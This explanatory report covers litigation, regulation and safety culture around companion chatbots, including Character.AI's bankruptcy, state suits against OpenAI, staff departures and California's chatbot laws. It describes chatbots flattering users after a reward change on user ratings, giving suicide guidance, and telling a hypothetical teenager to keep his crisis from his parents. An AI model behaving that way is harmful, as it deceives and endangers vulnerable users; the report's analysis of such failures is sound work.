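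Chatbots are expensive to run because the company pays for computing every time a user sends a message, and people who role-play for hours send many messages. If a user on a free plan doubles their use, much of that cost doubles too, but the user still pays nothing. Some costs are hard to classify as either operational or the result of litigation, such as the revenue Character.AI presumably lost by banning open-ended chat for minors.

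The referee approved the settlements one day before the company filed for bankruptcy, which suggests that the two were connected. The settlements may have bankrupted the company, or it may have waited to finish them before filing. The plan to sell the whole business suggests wider trouble, because a company whose only serious problem is lawsuits often tries to keep its business and pay the claims over time. But a sale could also attract buyers who want the technology without the lawsuits.

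The company's list of debts would be better evidence. Large unpaid cloud computing bills would point to the cost of running the service, and large unpaid settlements or legal fees would point to litigation. Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a permanent licence to one of the company's assets, Character.AI's intellectual property, CBS News reports. The licence is not exclusive, so the company can still sell the technology to somebody else.

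### Children and private chats in the sale

Character.AI's records of private conversations may also be valuable to a buyer. On 14 October Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, and a bipartisan group of states asked for protections for children and consumers in any sale. Nguyen (2026), in *Attorney General Rayfield Takes Action to Protect Kids and Consumers*, reports that the records include conversations about users' mental health. Some of these conversations were with personas that presented themselves as psychologists, therapists or doctors. Rayfield objected to selling this information "to the highest bidder".

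Bankruptcy law gives users' personal information some protection. If a company's privacy policy forbids selling this information, the court must appoint an independent privacy expert before approving a sale that breaks the policy. The protection is weaker if the policy allowed the company to transfer users' data along with the business, as many policies do. A buyer could also train another companion chatbot on the chats without publishing them, and a user who had confided in a persona might not see this as a breach of privacy until it happened.

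Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors is partly a company decision, so a buyer could reverse it wherever the law allows. The court could prevent this by making the ban a condition of the sale. That might lower the price and leave less money for people with claims, so protecting future users could conflict with compensating people the service has already harmed.

### Why states sue over safety claims

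Governments can sue without basing the case on a particular death. Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January 2026, alleging that the company presented its service as harmless entertainment while exposing children to sexual content and encouragement of self-harm. The bankruptcy doesn't automatically stop that case, because the rule that halts lawsuits exempts governments enforcing laws that protect the public. Kentucky can still seek an order against the company or a ruling on penalties, but would have to collect any money through the bankruptcy.

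In June, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued the company on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in the eight complaints, and the states share lawyers, but each sued in its own courts. The federal system for grouping lawsuits covers only federal cases, and California's covers only cases in California, so nine courts could consider much the same allegations separately.

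The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and especially parents, that its products were safe when they were not. They also say the company falsely described ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable". Their evidence of deception includes the 12+ and 13+ age ratings OpenAI gave its app and its allegedly broken pledge to spend more of its computing power on safety research. A second group of claims concerns the collection of children's data without proper consent. Iowa adds a separate claim about OpenAI's tests of autonomous agents, which has little to do with users' wellbeing.

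Consumer protection laws suit these allegations because they focus on what a company told its customers. Details vary, but many states follow the test used by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, which treats a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision. Suppose a company tells parents that its chatbot reliably responds to signs of suicidal thinking, although its own tests show that it often fails in long conversations. If a mother relies on that claim and lets her son use the chatbot, the company has deceived her even if he comes to no harm. A state could seek a penalty without showing that anyone died.

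A state can therefore avoid the hardest part of the families' cases, which is proving that a chatbot caused a particular person's death, but it still has to show that the company's statements were misleading. Evidence from a single death may help, but test results and internal reports would often be better. For example, a state could argue that ChatGPT was unsafe because GPT-5 failed 9% of OpenAI's own test conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI could answer that it published the result and that a reasonable parent doesn't take "safe" to mean perfect. Courts also tend to dismiss claims based on vague praise, such as "trustworthy", more readily than claims based on specific factual statements.

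Some states also forbid unfair practices, and those claims require some proof of causation. Under the FTC's test, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. A state would need evidence that the chatbot's design endangers people in general, but not proof of what happened in any one case.

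Section 230 and the First Amendment are weak defences to a deception claim, because OpenAI wrote its safety promises itself and has no right to advertise falsely. The defences could still matter where a state objects to ChatGPT's replies themselves.

However, families may receive nothing, because Florida's consumer protection act excludes claims for personal injury or death, and penalties go to the state. Florida courts can impose up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, so the total depends heavily on how they count violations. For one misleading advertisement seen by 10,000 teenagers, the maximum would be $10,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, if a judge counted the advertisement as one violation, and $100 million if the judge counted each teenager.

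Suing Altman personally increases the pressure on the company, but Florida has to show more than that he ran it. An executive can be liable for a company's deceptive practice if he knew about it and either took part in it or had the power to control it. Altman's public statements about safety may make it easier to prove that he took part. Proving that he knew would depend on what employees had told him before he made those statements.

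### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiries

The FTC has so far used its power to demand information. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Character Technologies, Google's parent Alphabet and Meta, to explain how they test companion chatbots, limit their effects on children and make money from users' attention. The companies must answer, but the FTC uses such orders to study an industry, and receiving one doesn't imply that a company broke the law.

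A subpoena in an investigation of a particular company is more serious. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had issued subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). A subpoena isn't a formal accusation, and the agency may close an investigation without filing a case.

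The FTC can act nationwide, but the states often have stronger remedies for a first offence. A federal court usually can't fine a company simply for deceiving people for the first time. The FTC often negotiates an order that restricts the company's future conduct, and can seek penalties if the company later breaks it. However, the agency can seek penalties immediately for violations of the federal rule on children's online data.

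### The social media cases as a guide

The social media litigation is several years ahead of the chatbot cases and has a similar structure. *California Cases to Watch in 2026* describes two groups of cases, one before Judge Kuhl in Los Angeles and another before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in federal court in Oakland. The federal group includes thousands of claims by families, school districts, states and Native American tribes. No court could try them all, so the judges planned to start with a few test cases, known as bellwethers. A test verdict doesn't bind the other plaintiffs, but it gives both sides a better idea of how juries respond to the evidence.

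The first Los Angeles test case produced the March 2026 verdict for a young woman known as K.G.M. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube, which Google owns. The companies had argued that other problems in her life explained her poor mental health. The verdict is somewhat encouraging for chatbot plaintiffs, because the jury accepted that an app's design could be a substantial factor in a psychological injury that also had other causes.

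The comparison is limited because K.G.M. was alive and could describe to the jury how the apps had affected her, whereas in many of the chatbot cases the user has died. But she had no equivalent of a chat log, which records the product's messages to the user at the worst moment. A jury might find such a record more persuasive than any expert on addictive design, or might conclude from earlier messages that the user had already decided to die.

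The states' case against Meta suggests when a company might settle. More than 30 states sued Meta in federal court in October 2023. Almost three years later, the judge mostly denied both sides' requests for summary judgment and scheduled a trial for August 2026, according to Law360's *Meta Social Media Addiction MDL Headed For August Trial*. The jury would have been advisory, so the judge could have reached a different decision. Meta settled that August. Bernard and Hendrix suggest that the settlement encouraged attorneys general to take on OpenAI, whose alleged conduct they describe in similar terms.

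OpenAI may also wait to see whether its defences succeed before it offers the states much money. But it could lose more in the government suits than from individual verdicts of the size K.G.M. won. If all 33 coordinated plaintiffs received $6 million each, the total would be $198 million. New Mexico alone won $375 million from Meta. The state's consumer protection law allows up to $5,000 per violation, so the award required at least 75,000 violations. If nine states each won that much from OpenAI, OpenAI would owe almost $3.4 billion. These totals are only illustrations, because Meta's verdicts could change on appeal and juries may value a death much more highly than K.G.M.'s injuries.

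A settlement with governments could also change the product in ways that a jury's award of damages can't. OpenAI could agree to stronger age checks, limits on sycophancy or regular outside tests of long conversations, and a court could enforce those promises. To find out whether these measures worked, a state would need access to the company's data for years after the settlement. Without it, officials might confirm that OpenAI had installed an age check but not learn how many children got past it.

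## Staff departures and safety culture at the companies

Safety culture is the set of shared habits that determine whether people in an organisation raise warnings and whether anyone with authority acts on them. Many safety staff have left chatbot companies since 2024, and some blame their employers' safety culture for how the companies treated users. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 also cite whistleblowers, according to Bernard and Hendrix.

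The term "safety culture" comes from nuclear power, where an advisory group to the UN's nuclear agency introduced it after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. The operators had switched off safety systems to finish a test, and nobody had properly explained to them a dangerous flaw known to the reactor's designers. Aviation had a similar problem in 1977, when two jumbo jets collided on a runway in Tenerife, killing 583 people. A flight engineer had asked whether the other plane was out of the way, but his captain continued the take-off. Airlines now train junior crew to speak up and captains to listen.

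David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned after three and a half years and wrote in *The Atlantic* in October 2026 that AI companies weren't being "nearly careful enough", according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He thinks they need the rigour of a nuclear plant. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. Safety work is harder for a chatbot company than for an airline, because plane crashes are widely reported and independent investigators publish their causes. A chatbot user can become ill in private, so the company has to look for harm that it might otherwise never find out about.

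Outsiders can judge a company's safety culture indirectly by checking whether a launch date moves when tests need more time and whether anyone outside the product team can stop a launch. They can also check whether employees who object get a hearing or lose their jobs, which their colleagues notice. The public record is biased towards failures because quietly stopped launches seldom make the news, though OpenAI did publicly delay a new voice mode in June 2024, partly to make it better at refusing certain requests.

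### The launch of GPT-4o

OpenAI introduced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Adam Raine's parents allege that Sam Altman brought the date forward to beat Google and that this cut months of planned safety testing to one week. The Star reports that other plaintiffs, including Sam Nelson's family, also claim OpenAI rushed the model out without proper tests.

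The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that the team testing GPT-4o for catastrophic risks had about a week to finish, and that OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before it knew the results. A member of the team confirmed the schedule to the newspaper, saying that a week had been enough to complete the tests but wasn't the best way to do them. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, though it admitted that the launch had been stressful. The one-week schedule is fairly well established, but the motive for it is still only alleged.

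More time for safety testing might not have helped Raine. The team was checking whether GPT-4o could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computers, among other risks. Those tests could have run for six months without revealing how the model treats a lonely teenager who confides in it every night. OpenAI had also updated the model several times before he died. The rushed schedule is good evidence of how the company treated its safety process, but it only weakly supports the claim that the rush caused his death. His parents also allege that OpenAI instructed the model, five days before the launch, not to end conversations about self-harm, and that allegation is more closely connected to his death.

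OpenAI had an early sign that people might become attached to GPT-4o. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that outside testers who tried the model's humanlike voice thanked it more often than usual, and some told it "I'll miss you" at the end. The company responded by setting up its joint study with MIT, as a company with a good safety culture should. But the study began that autumn, after OpenAI had released the model.

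### The flattering update of April 2025

The best-documented decision is OpenAI's release of an unusually sycophantic version of GPT-4o in April 2025, because the company published its own account a week later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that engineers had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

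A small change in how much each reward counts can reverse a model's behaviour. Suppose that a flattering reply scores one point lower than an honest one on the main reward but two points higher on user ratings. If the main reward counts for 90% of the total and the ratings for 10%, the flattering reply comes out behind:

0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 2 = −0.7

If the ratings count for 40%, it comes out ahead:

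0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 2 = +0.2

Training then makes flattery more common. Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used the feedback, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*.

The new version did well in automated tests, and users in a small trial liked it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers thought it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, even though the company had discussed the problem for some time and had researchers working on emotional reliance. Its rival Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, although OpenAI also checked answers about suicide and health. Managers therefore had to weigh good results against a few testers' impressions, and they decided to launch, which OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

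OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel to discuss it on Slack, the company's messaging system. Both accounts could be true if the team never raised its concern in a formal review. The Slack messages would show who read the warning before the launch, so lawyers on both sides will want them.

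The release finished on Friday 25 April. Users complained at once, and OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday. The company explained its mistake in more detail than most companies would have, and promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch.

However, the flattering version was fully available for only a few days, so it can't account for most of the harms in the lawsuits. Raine died two weeks before its release, and Allan Brooks began his conversations about mathematics after OpenAI withdrew it. The late-March version that OpenAI restored is more important. Altman publicly described the last couple of updates, which included that one, as too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept it to avoid losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

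### What the company measured

According to the same investigation, Nick Turley, who later led ChatGPT's product team, had OpenAI hire a firm in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot. Some researchers objected that usage wasn't the point of their work. By April 2025 the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure of success, and the flattering version had done well on it.

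OpenAI says it aims for "healthy engagement" and that people return to a product because it is useful. That is often true, but the return rate doesn't distinguish contented users from desperate ones. Suppose a company gives 100,000 people a new version that raises the share returning the next day from 50% to 51% but causes a serious crisis in one user out of 50,000. About 1,000 more people would return, and two would be in crisis. Those two might well be talking to the chatbot day and night, and if so they would count as successes in the trial.

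OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for psychological distress. This may explain why the company did nothing when, as Raine's parents allege, its software classed hundreds of his messages as self-harm content. Another warning came in March 2025, when Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman forwarded the emails to colleagues and asked them to look into the matter.

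Some employees had seen the danger much earlier. In 2020 the companion app Replika ran on OpenAI's technology, and some of its users said they needed their companions to cope with depression or suicidal thoughts. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested the underlying model and found that it sometimes gave disturbing guidance about suicide and eating disorders. Colleagues argued over whether adults should be free to use such an app, and OpenAI and Replika eventually parted ways. Krueger told the newspaper that some of the later harm to ChatGPT's users had been foreseen.

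OpenAI made ChatGPT safer in August 2025 with GPT-5, but many users found it cold. That October Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that the company faced more competitive pressure than ever before and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. This shows that the product team regarded the chatbot's cooler manner as a commercial problem within three months of GPT-5's release, but not that OpenAI gave up any safeguard to reach the goal.

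### The account behind the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school, and then herself. OpenAI's software had flagged her ChatGPT account eight months earlier over conversations about gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed telling the Canadian police, and management decided against it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. Fortune (2026), describing the same report, attributes the decision to the employees themselves. OpenAI closed the account, but Van Rootselaar opened another, which the company says it discovered only after the shooting.

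Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told Canada's AI minister in a letter that the company had not contacted the police because reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning", which its rules then required. She wrote that OpenAI had since relaxed its criteria, because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. She said it would have reported the account under the new rules. Altman later apologised to the town.

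The victims' lawyers blame the people who decided not to tell the police, rather than the rule. In September 2026, 30 people who had been at the school sued OpenAI and Altman, joining seven families who had sued in April. They allege that trained investigators found a credible threat and recommended telling the police, but that the department in charge of public relations, under Chris Lehane, overruled them (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). British Columbia also sued, claiming that the company's leadership rejected an internal recommendation, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

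Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that neither Lehane nor public relations played any part in the decision. The investigators report to Kwon. The plaintiffs make their claim about Lehane "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use when they expect to find evidence but don't have it yet. No court has ruled on the claim.

In both accounts, employees noticed the danger and raised it, so part of OpenAI's safety culture worked. If Kwon is right, the rule demanded too much certainty, and better criteria could fix the problem. Better criteria would achieve little if the plaintiffs are right, because someone worried about publicity could overrule the people applying them. An outside reviewer would help in either case. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people examining the safety systems are the ones who profit from the technology.

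The decision looks easier in hindsight than it was. To judge it fairly, a court would need to know how many similar accounts the team reviewed that summer and how many of those users went on to hurt anyone. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, the Canadian law professor Michael Geist (2026) argues that companies should be open about how they make these decisions rather than make more reports to the police, because any broader reporting rule exposes more private conversations.

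OpenAI moved to dismiss the suits in September (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*) and again in December. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. As in Raine's case, these totals don't show what the chatbot said the rest of the time. Outsiders may soon be able to check, because a judge rejected OpenAI's request to keep all the conversations sealed and allowed only narrow redactions.

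### Departures over user wellbeing

Andrea Vallone founded OpenAI's model policy team and led its research on how ChatGPT should respond to users who show signs of emotional dependence or mental illness. She left around the end of 2025 and joined Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development* reports that two people familiar with her exit said OpenAI had given her an "impossible" mission. Vallone did not comment. OpenAI said it was looking for a successor.

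Zoë Hitzig, a researcher and economist, resigned from OpenAI as it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, and explained why in a New York Times essay in February 2026. She wrote that people had told the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and beliefs because they thought it had no ulterior agenda, and that advertising would give the company a motive to exploit what they had said. OpenAI says that advertisements don't influence ChatGPT's answers and that it doesn't show conversations to advertisers. These statements about current practice don't fully address Hitzig's concern, because she was mainly predicting what the business model would lead to.

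OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a vice president responsible for product policy, in January 2026, saying that she had discriminated against a male colleague on the basis of sex. She had opposed the company's plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. She calls the accusation "absolutely false", and the company says her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised, according to Landymore, who cites the Wall Street Journal. To judge whether the stated reason was genuine or a pretext, an outsider would need to see the complaint against her and how OpenAI had treated similar ones. Without those records, her dismissal shouldn't count as evidence that OpenAI punishes dissent, although it may still have made colleagues more cautious.

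### Departures over catastrophic risk

Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI is the best known, but it had little to do with chatbot users. He co-led the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. He left in May 2024, days after the launch of GPT-4o, and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

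Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks) and that about 16 remained by August. He described those who left as giving up individually, without coordinating.

Steven Adler belongs in both groups. At OpenAI he worked on product safety and later on tests for dangerous capabilities. Announcing his departure in January 2025, he said he was terrified by the pace of AI development and called the race towards general intelligence a very risky gamble. He later turned to users' mental health and analysed the transcript of Brooks's conversations. In October 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would allow erotica for adults. Adler responded with an essay asking the company to prove that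 it had mitigated those issues.

Several other senior people left OpenAI in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems; Joshua Achiam, who had led work on the company's mission; Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams; and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who stayed less than a year. None of the four appears to have said publicly that they left because of a dispute over safety. Heidecke's exit mattered for both users' wellbeing and catastrophic risk, because his department had worked on both.

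Heidecke left as OpenAI put its safety and research teams under one executive, Mia Glaese, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. WIRED reported that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the company was training models much faster and that "release cycles have come down greatly". The merger could let safety staff influence a model while engineers are still training it. It also makes one executive responsible for both safety and research progress, a conflict that nuclear regulators try to avoid by keeping inspectors independent of plant operators.

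### Google, Meta and Character.AI

In one of the most important departures from Google, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas left in 2021 because they found the company too cautious. It had considered a chatbot they built there too risky to release. They founded Character Technologies, which launched Character.AI in 2022. Staff who leave for this reason can therefore affect the risks to users as much as those who leave because they find a company careless. Google hired both men back in 2024 and licensed their technology, in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion.

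Google had become less cautious by then. In April 2023, Bloomberg reported that employees had called Bard, the forerunner of Gemini, "worse than useless" and asked the company not to launch it. The head of responsible AI allegedly changed a risk assessment that said Bard wasn't ready. Google said responsible AI remained a top priority.

Character.AI's problem may have been a lack of safety staff in the first place. When Megan Garcia sued in October 2024, the company said it had hired a head of trust and safety and a head of content policy in the previous six months, which would put both hires after her son's death. The company already had millions of users, many of them young, though a start-up with few employees can't hire for every role at once.

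The strongest evidence about safety culture at Meta is the company's internal rules for its chatbots, parts of which Reuters published in August 2025. The rules allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Legal, policy and engineering staff and the company's chief ethicist had approved the rules. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called those passages mistakes and removed them. The rules came out without anyone having to resign, and Meta had approved them despite having plenty of reviewers. The number of safety staff and how often they leave are therefore poor measures of how well a company protects its users.

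### Whether departures lead to harm

At OpenAI, the dates mostly count against the simplest explanation, that departures remove the people who know how to prevent harm. Vallone, Hitzig, Beiermeister and Heidecke all left after the deaths of Adam Raine and Zane Shamblin. The experts on ChatGPT's tone were still at the company in April 2025 and correctly noticed that the new version was wrong, but they lacked the authority to stop it. The explanation does have some support. Krueger and Adler had both dealt with Replika's users in 2020, and both had left by the end of 2024, so the company had lost some of its experience of emotional dependence before the worst months of 2025.

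Safety experts also move between companies. Fortune (2024) described Anthropic as the main beneficiary of departures from OpenAI, and Vallone now works there under Leike. OpenAI has also hired a safety veteran from Anthropic, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Recruits Anthropic AI Safety Veteran Amid Senior Staff Departures*. Such moves may not reduce the industry's overall expertise, but that doesn't help people using the chatbot that lost its experts. The effect of the 2026 departures on ChatGPT may only become visible in later models. Researchers could look for it by giving successive models the same long test conversations.

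Competition is a more convincing explanation for both the departures and the harms. A company under competitive pressure has less time for testing and more reason to value daily use, and staff who want to slow down become frustrated. Turley's "Code Orange" and Chen's memo on shorter release cycles are direct evidence of this pressure. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East also links several departures to disputes over resources as OpenAI moved money from experimental research to ChatGPT.

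But competition can't be the whole cause, since rival companies face it too and their chatbots scored very differently in the tests of delusional conversations described earlier. Managers evidently have some choice about how to respond to it.

It is also possible that departures do no harm themselves and only reveal what a company already knew, as in Krueger's account of the Replika dispute. However, most of what the public knows about the April 2025 update came from OpenAI's own statement and from people who apparently still worked there. Some people who left OpenAI quietly before May 2024 may have had serious concerns. Until then, the company asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing very valuable shares. It dropped this practice after Vox exposed it.

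Many departures have ordinary explanations. Successful start-ups make early employees rich enough to leave, and competitors offer them very high salaries. If 15% of staff leave in a normal year, a safety department of 100 people will lose 15 without any dispute, and journalists will report the senior departures. Anthropic loses people too. Mrinank Sharma, the first author of its study of 1.5 million Claude conversations, resigned in February 2026 with a letter warning that the world was in peril.

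Ordinary turnover doesn't explain Kokotajlo's figures, though. At 15% a year, a group of 30 would lose about three people in eight months:

30 × 0.15 × 8/12 = 3

OpenAI lost about 14 staff who worked on catastrophic risk, according to Kokotajlo. He is a critic of the company and gave round numbers, but even half as many departures would be unusual. There are no comparable figures for staff who worked on users' wellbeing, so the evidence of an exodus among them is limited to a few prominent departures.

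### How lawyers can use this evidence

A resignation helps a plaintiff mainly by identifying someone who can testify about what the company knew. It doesn't prove that a chatbot was defective or that its maker was careless. Courts generally don't accept a statement made outside court as proof of what it says, so Hitzig's essay would not be enough without her testimony. An internal warning is easier to use, because a plaintiff can offer a Slack message about sycophancy to show that managers were warned, whether or not the warning was correct. OpenAI's published account of the April update is also useful, because a plaintiff can use a company's own statements against it.

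Knowledge matters most for punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating the victim. Under California law, the most likely basis for them in these cases is malice, which includes despicable conduct "with a willful and conscious disregard" of other people's safety. A company is liable for punitive damages only if an officer, a director or a manager with real power over company policy took part in the conduct or approved it, so a warning from a junior engineer isn't enough. This rule gives the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs a legal reason to allege that Altman ratified the decision not to call the police. After a death, the claim for punitive damages normally belongs to the dead person's estate, and relatives can't recover punitive damages for their own loss.

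In the classic 1981 case *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company*, a California appeal court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over the Ford Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could catch fire when the car was hit from behind. The court did so because Ford's managers had known from crash tests that the tank was dangerous and had decided against inexpensive improvements. A plaintiff suing OpenAI would similarly want test results that reached senior managers, which would be far more persuasive than a former employee's opinion of the safety culture.

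Releasing the flattering update was probably not malicious by this standard, since OpenAI withdrew it within days. Shamblin's parents could make a better argument about the months that followed. On 2 May 2025 the company acknowledged in writing that sycophancy could raise concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. It then kept GPT-4o as the default model until August, and Shamblin died in July. OpenAI would answer that it was working on the problem throughout, and that Altman had called the earlier versions annoying, not dangerous. Raine's parents can't use the May statement to show what the company knew before their son died in April.

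The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should seldom reach ten times the compensation. If a jury awarded an estate $5 million in compensation, a punitive award of $50 million or more would be unlikely to survive an appeal.

The restrictions on evidence of later repairs cover only changes made after the injury in question. OpenAI promised in May 2025 to block launches over a model's behaviour, which was after Raine's death but before Shamblin's. Shamblin's parents could therefore ask a jury whether the company had kept its promise, while Raine's parents might not be able to use it to support their negligence claim.

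The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs may be able to use OpenAI's new rules on contacting the police as evidence. In her letter of 26 February 2026, O'Leary wrote that the company had begun refining its criteria several months earlier, which probably means before the shooting. If so, the federal ban on evidence of later repairs would not apply to those early changes. The plaintiffs could then ask why OpenAI had not applied the new criteria to accounts it had already closed for violence.

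## Wellbeing harm compared with catastrophic risk and legal compliance

Before launching GPT-4o in May 2024, OpenAI tested whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon, but the company had no launch test for flattery. Companies choose tests based on what they count as a safety problem. The wellbeing framing focuses on individual users, the catastrophic framing on rare disasters, and the compliance framing on legal duties.

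| | Wellbeing | Catastrophic | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at risk | Users and those close to them | Large numbers of people, most of whom may never have used the system | Whoever the statute protects, often children |
| What counts as an incident | An injury connected with conversations | One event above a high threshold | A breach of a duty, even if it hurts nobody |
| What companies measure | Replies over whole conversations and, ideally, users' later health | Dangerous capabilities and the strength of safeguards | Notices, protocols, age checks and reports |
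| Who can enforce it | Injured users and their families | Mainly governments | Governments, and users if the statute lets them sue |

One rule can fall under both the wellbeing and compliance framings. For example, a law that requires a crisis protocol turns a wellbeing concern into a compliance duty. But the framings often lead to different conclusions about the same events.

### One teenager's conversations

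Suppose a 16-year-old boy in California talks to a general-purpose chatbot about suicide on 60 nights in the first half of 2026, for two hours each night. He gave his real age when he signed up. The chatbot refers him to a crisis line on 50 of those nights. In May it starts agreeing with him that his parents are better off not knowing. In June he attempts suicide and survives with a serious injury.

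Judged by the user's wellbeing, something had gone wrong by May, before any physical injury. An investigator would need to read the whole log, because the 50 referrals look reassuring to anyone who hasn't seen the replies about his parents. The family could sue for negligence or defective design, but they would have to prove that better replies would probably have prevented the attempt.

The company may have done most of what the law required, and the harm would not count as a catastrophic incident because the conversations injured only one person.

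### What the chatbot laws require

California's first law on the subject, *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, a definition that probably includes ChatGPT. A company must maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. It must also tell users that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person could be misled. At least every three hours, it must remind users it knows to be minors to take a break.

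The boy would never have seen that reminder, because he stopped after two hours each night. It is also unclear whether the ten nights without a referral broke the law, which requires a company to maintain a protocol but doesn't say that the protocol must work every time. If a judge found violations, the boy could seek a court order, legal fees, and either his actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever was greater. He would still have to show that the violations had injured him.

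From July 2027, companies must report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year. The boy's conversations would add 50 to the total for 2026, but the ten missed nights and the replies about his parents would not appear. A rising total could mean that the software was detecting danger better or that more users were in danger. An outside audit might show which, but lawmakers amended the bill to replace audits with self-reporting. The bill lost some support because of the amendments, according to a California Legislature analysis.

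In the same year, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept minors away from any companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis written for legislators, reports that Common Sense Media, which had sponsored the vetoed bill, joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure. The two dropped it after child safety groups objected, and legislators then built on the proposal in a new bill. Named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, the bill passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the California Senate's *A Victory for Children*. Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. OpenAI supported the bill, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (2026).

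Most of the new duties start in July 2027. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), limits a child to one hour per session and two hours a day unless a parent changes the settings. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from discouraging a child from raising health or safety concerns with an appropriate adult, much as the boy's chatbot did in May. They must also take reasonable measures to prevent excessive flattery, claims of sentience and encouragement to rely on the chatbot for emotional support.

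The law also requires a company to have effective controls against the weakening of safeguards in long conversations if it turns on persistent memory by default for users aged 16 and 17.

Under the final text, a company that determines there is a "credible and imminent threat" of self-harm must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. Lecher writes that companies will have to alert parents, but the second option lets them avoid doing so. The version that the Assembly committee analysed in July would have required notice to linked parents within 12 hours of a substantial risk of harm. The change to imminent threats matters for a boy who talks about suicide for months, because he may not seem to be in imminent danger on any particular night.

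Adam's Law deletes SB 243's special duties towards known minors, and California laws normally take effect on the 1 January after the governor signs them. If the deletion takes effect then, neither law seems to require companies to send minors the three-hour reminder in the first half of 2027.

Adam's Law brings back outside audits in 2029 but exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue until 2032. The exemption would probably have covered Character.AI. It protects small companies from a heavy cost, but many companion services are small, and companions did much worse than general assistants in Brewster and colleagues' test with simulated teenagers.

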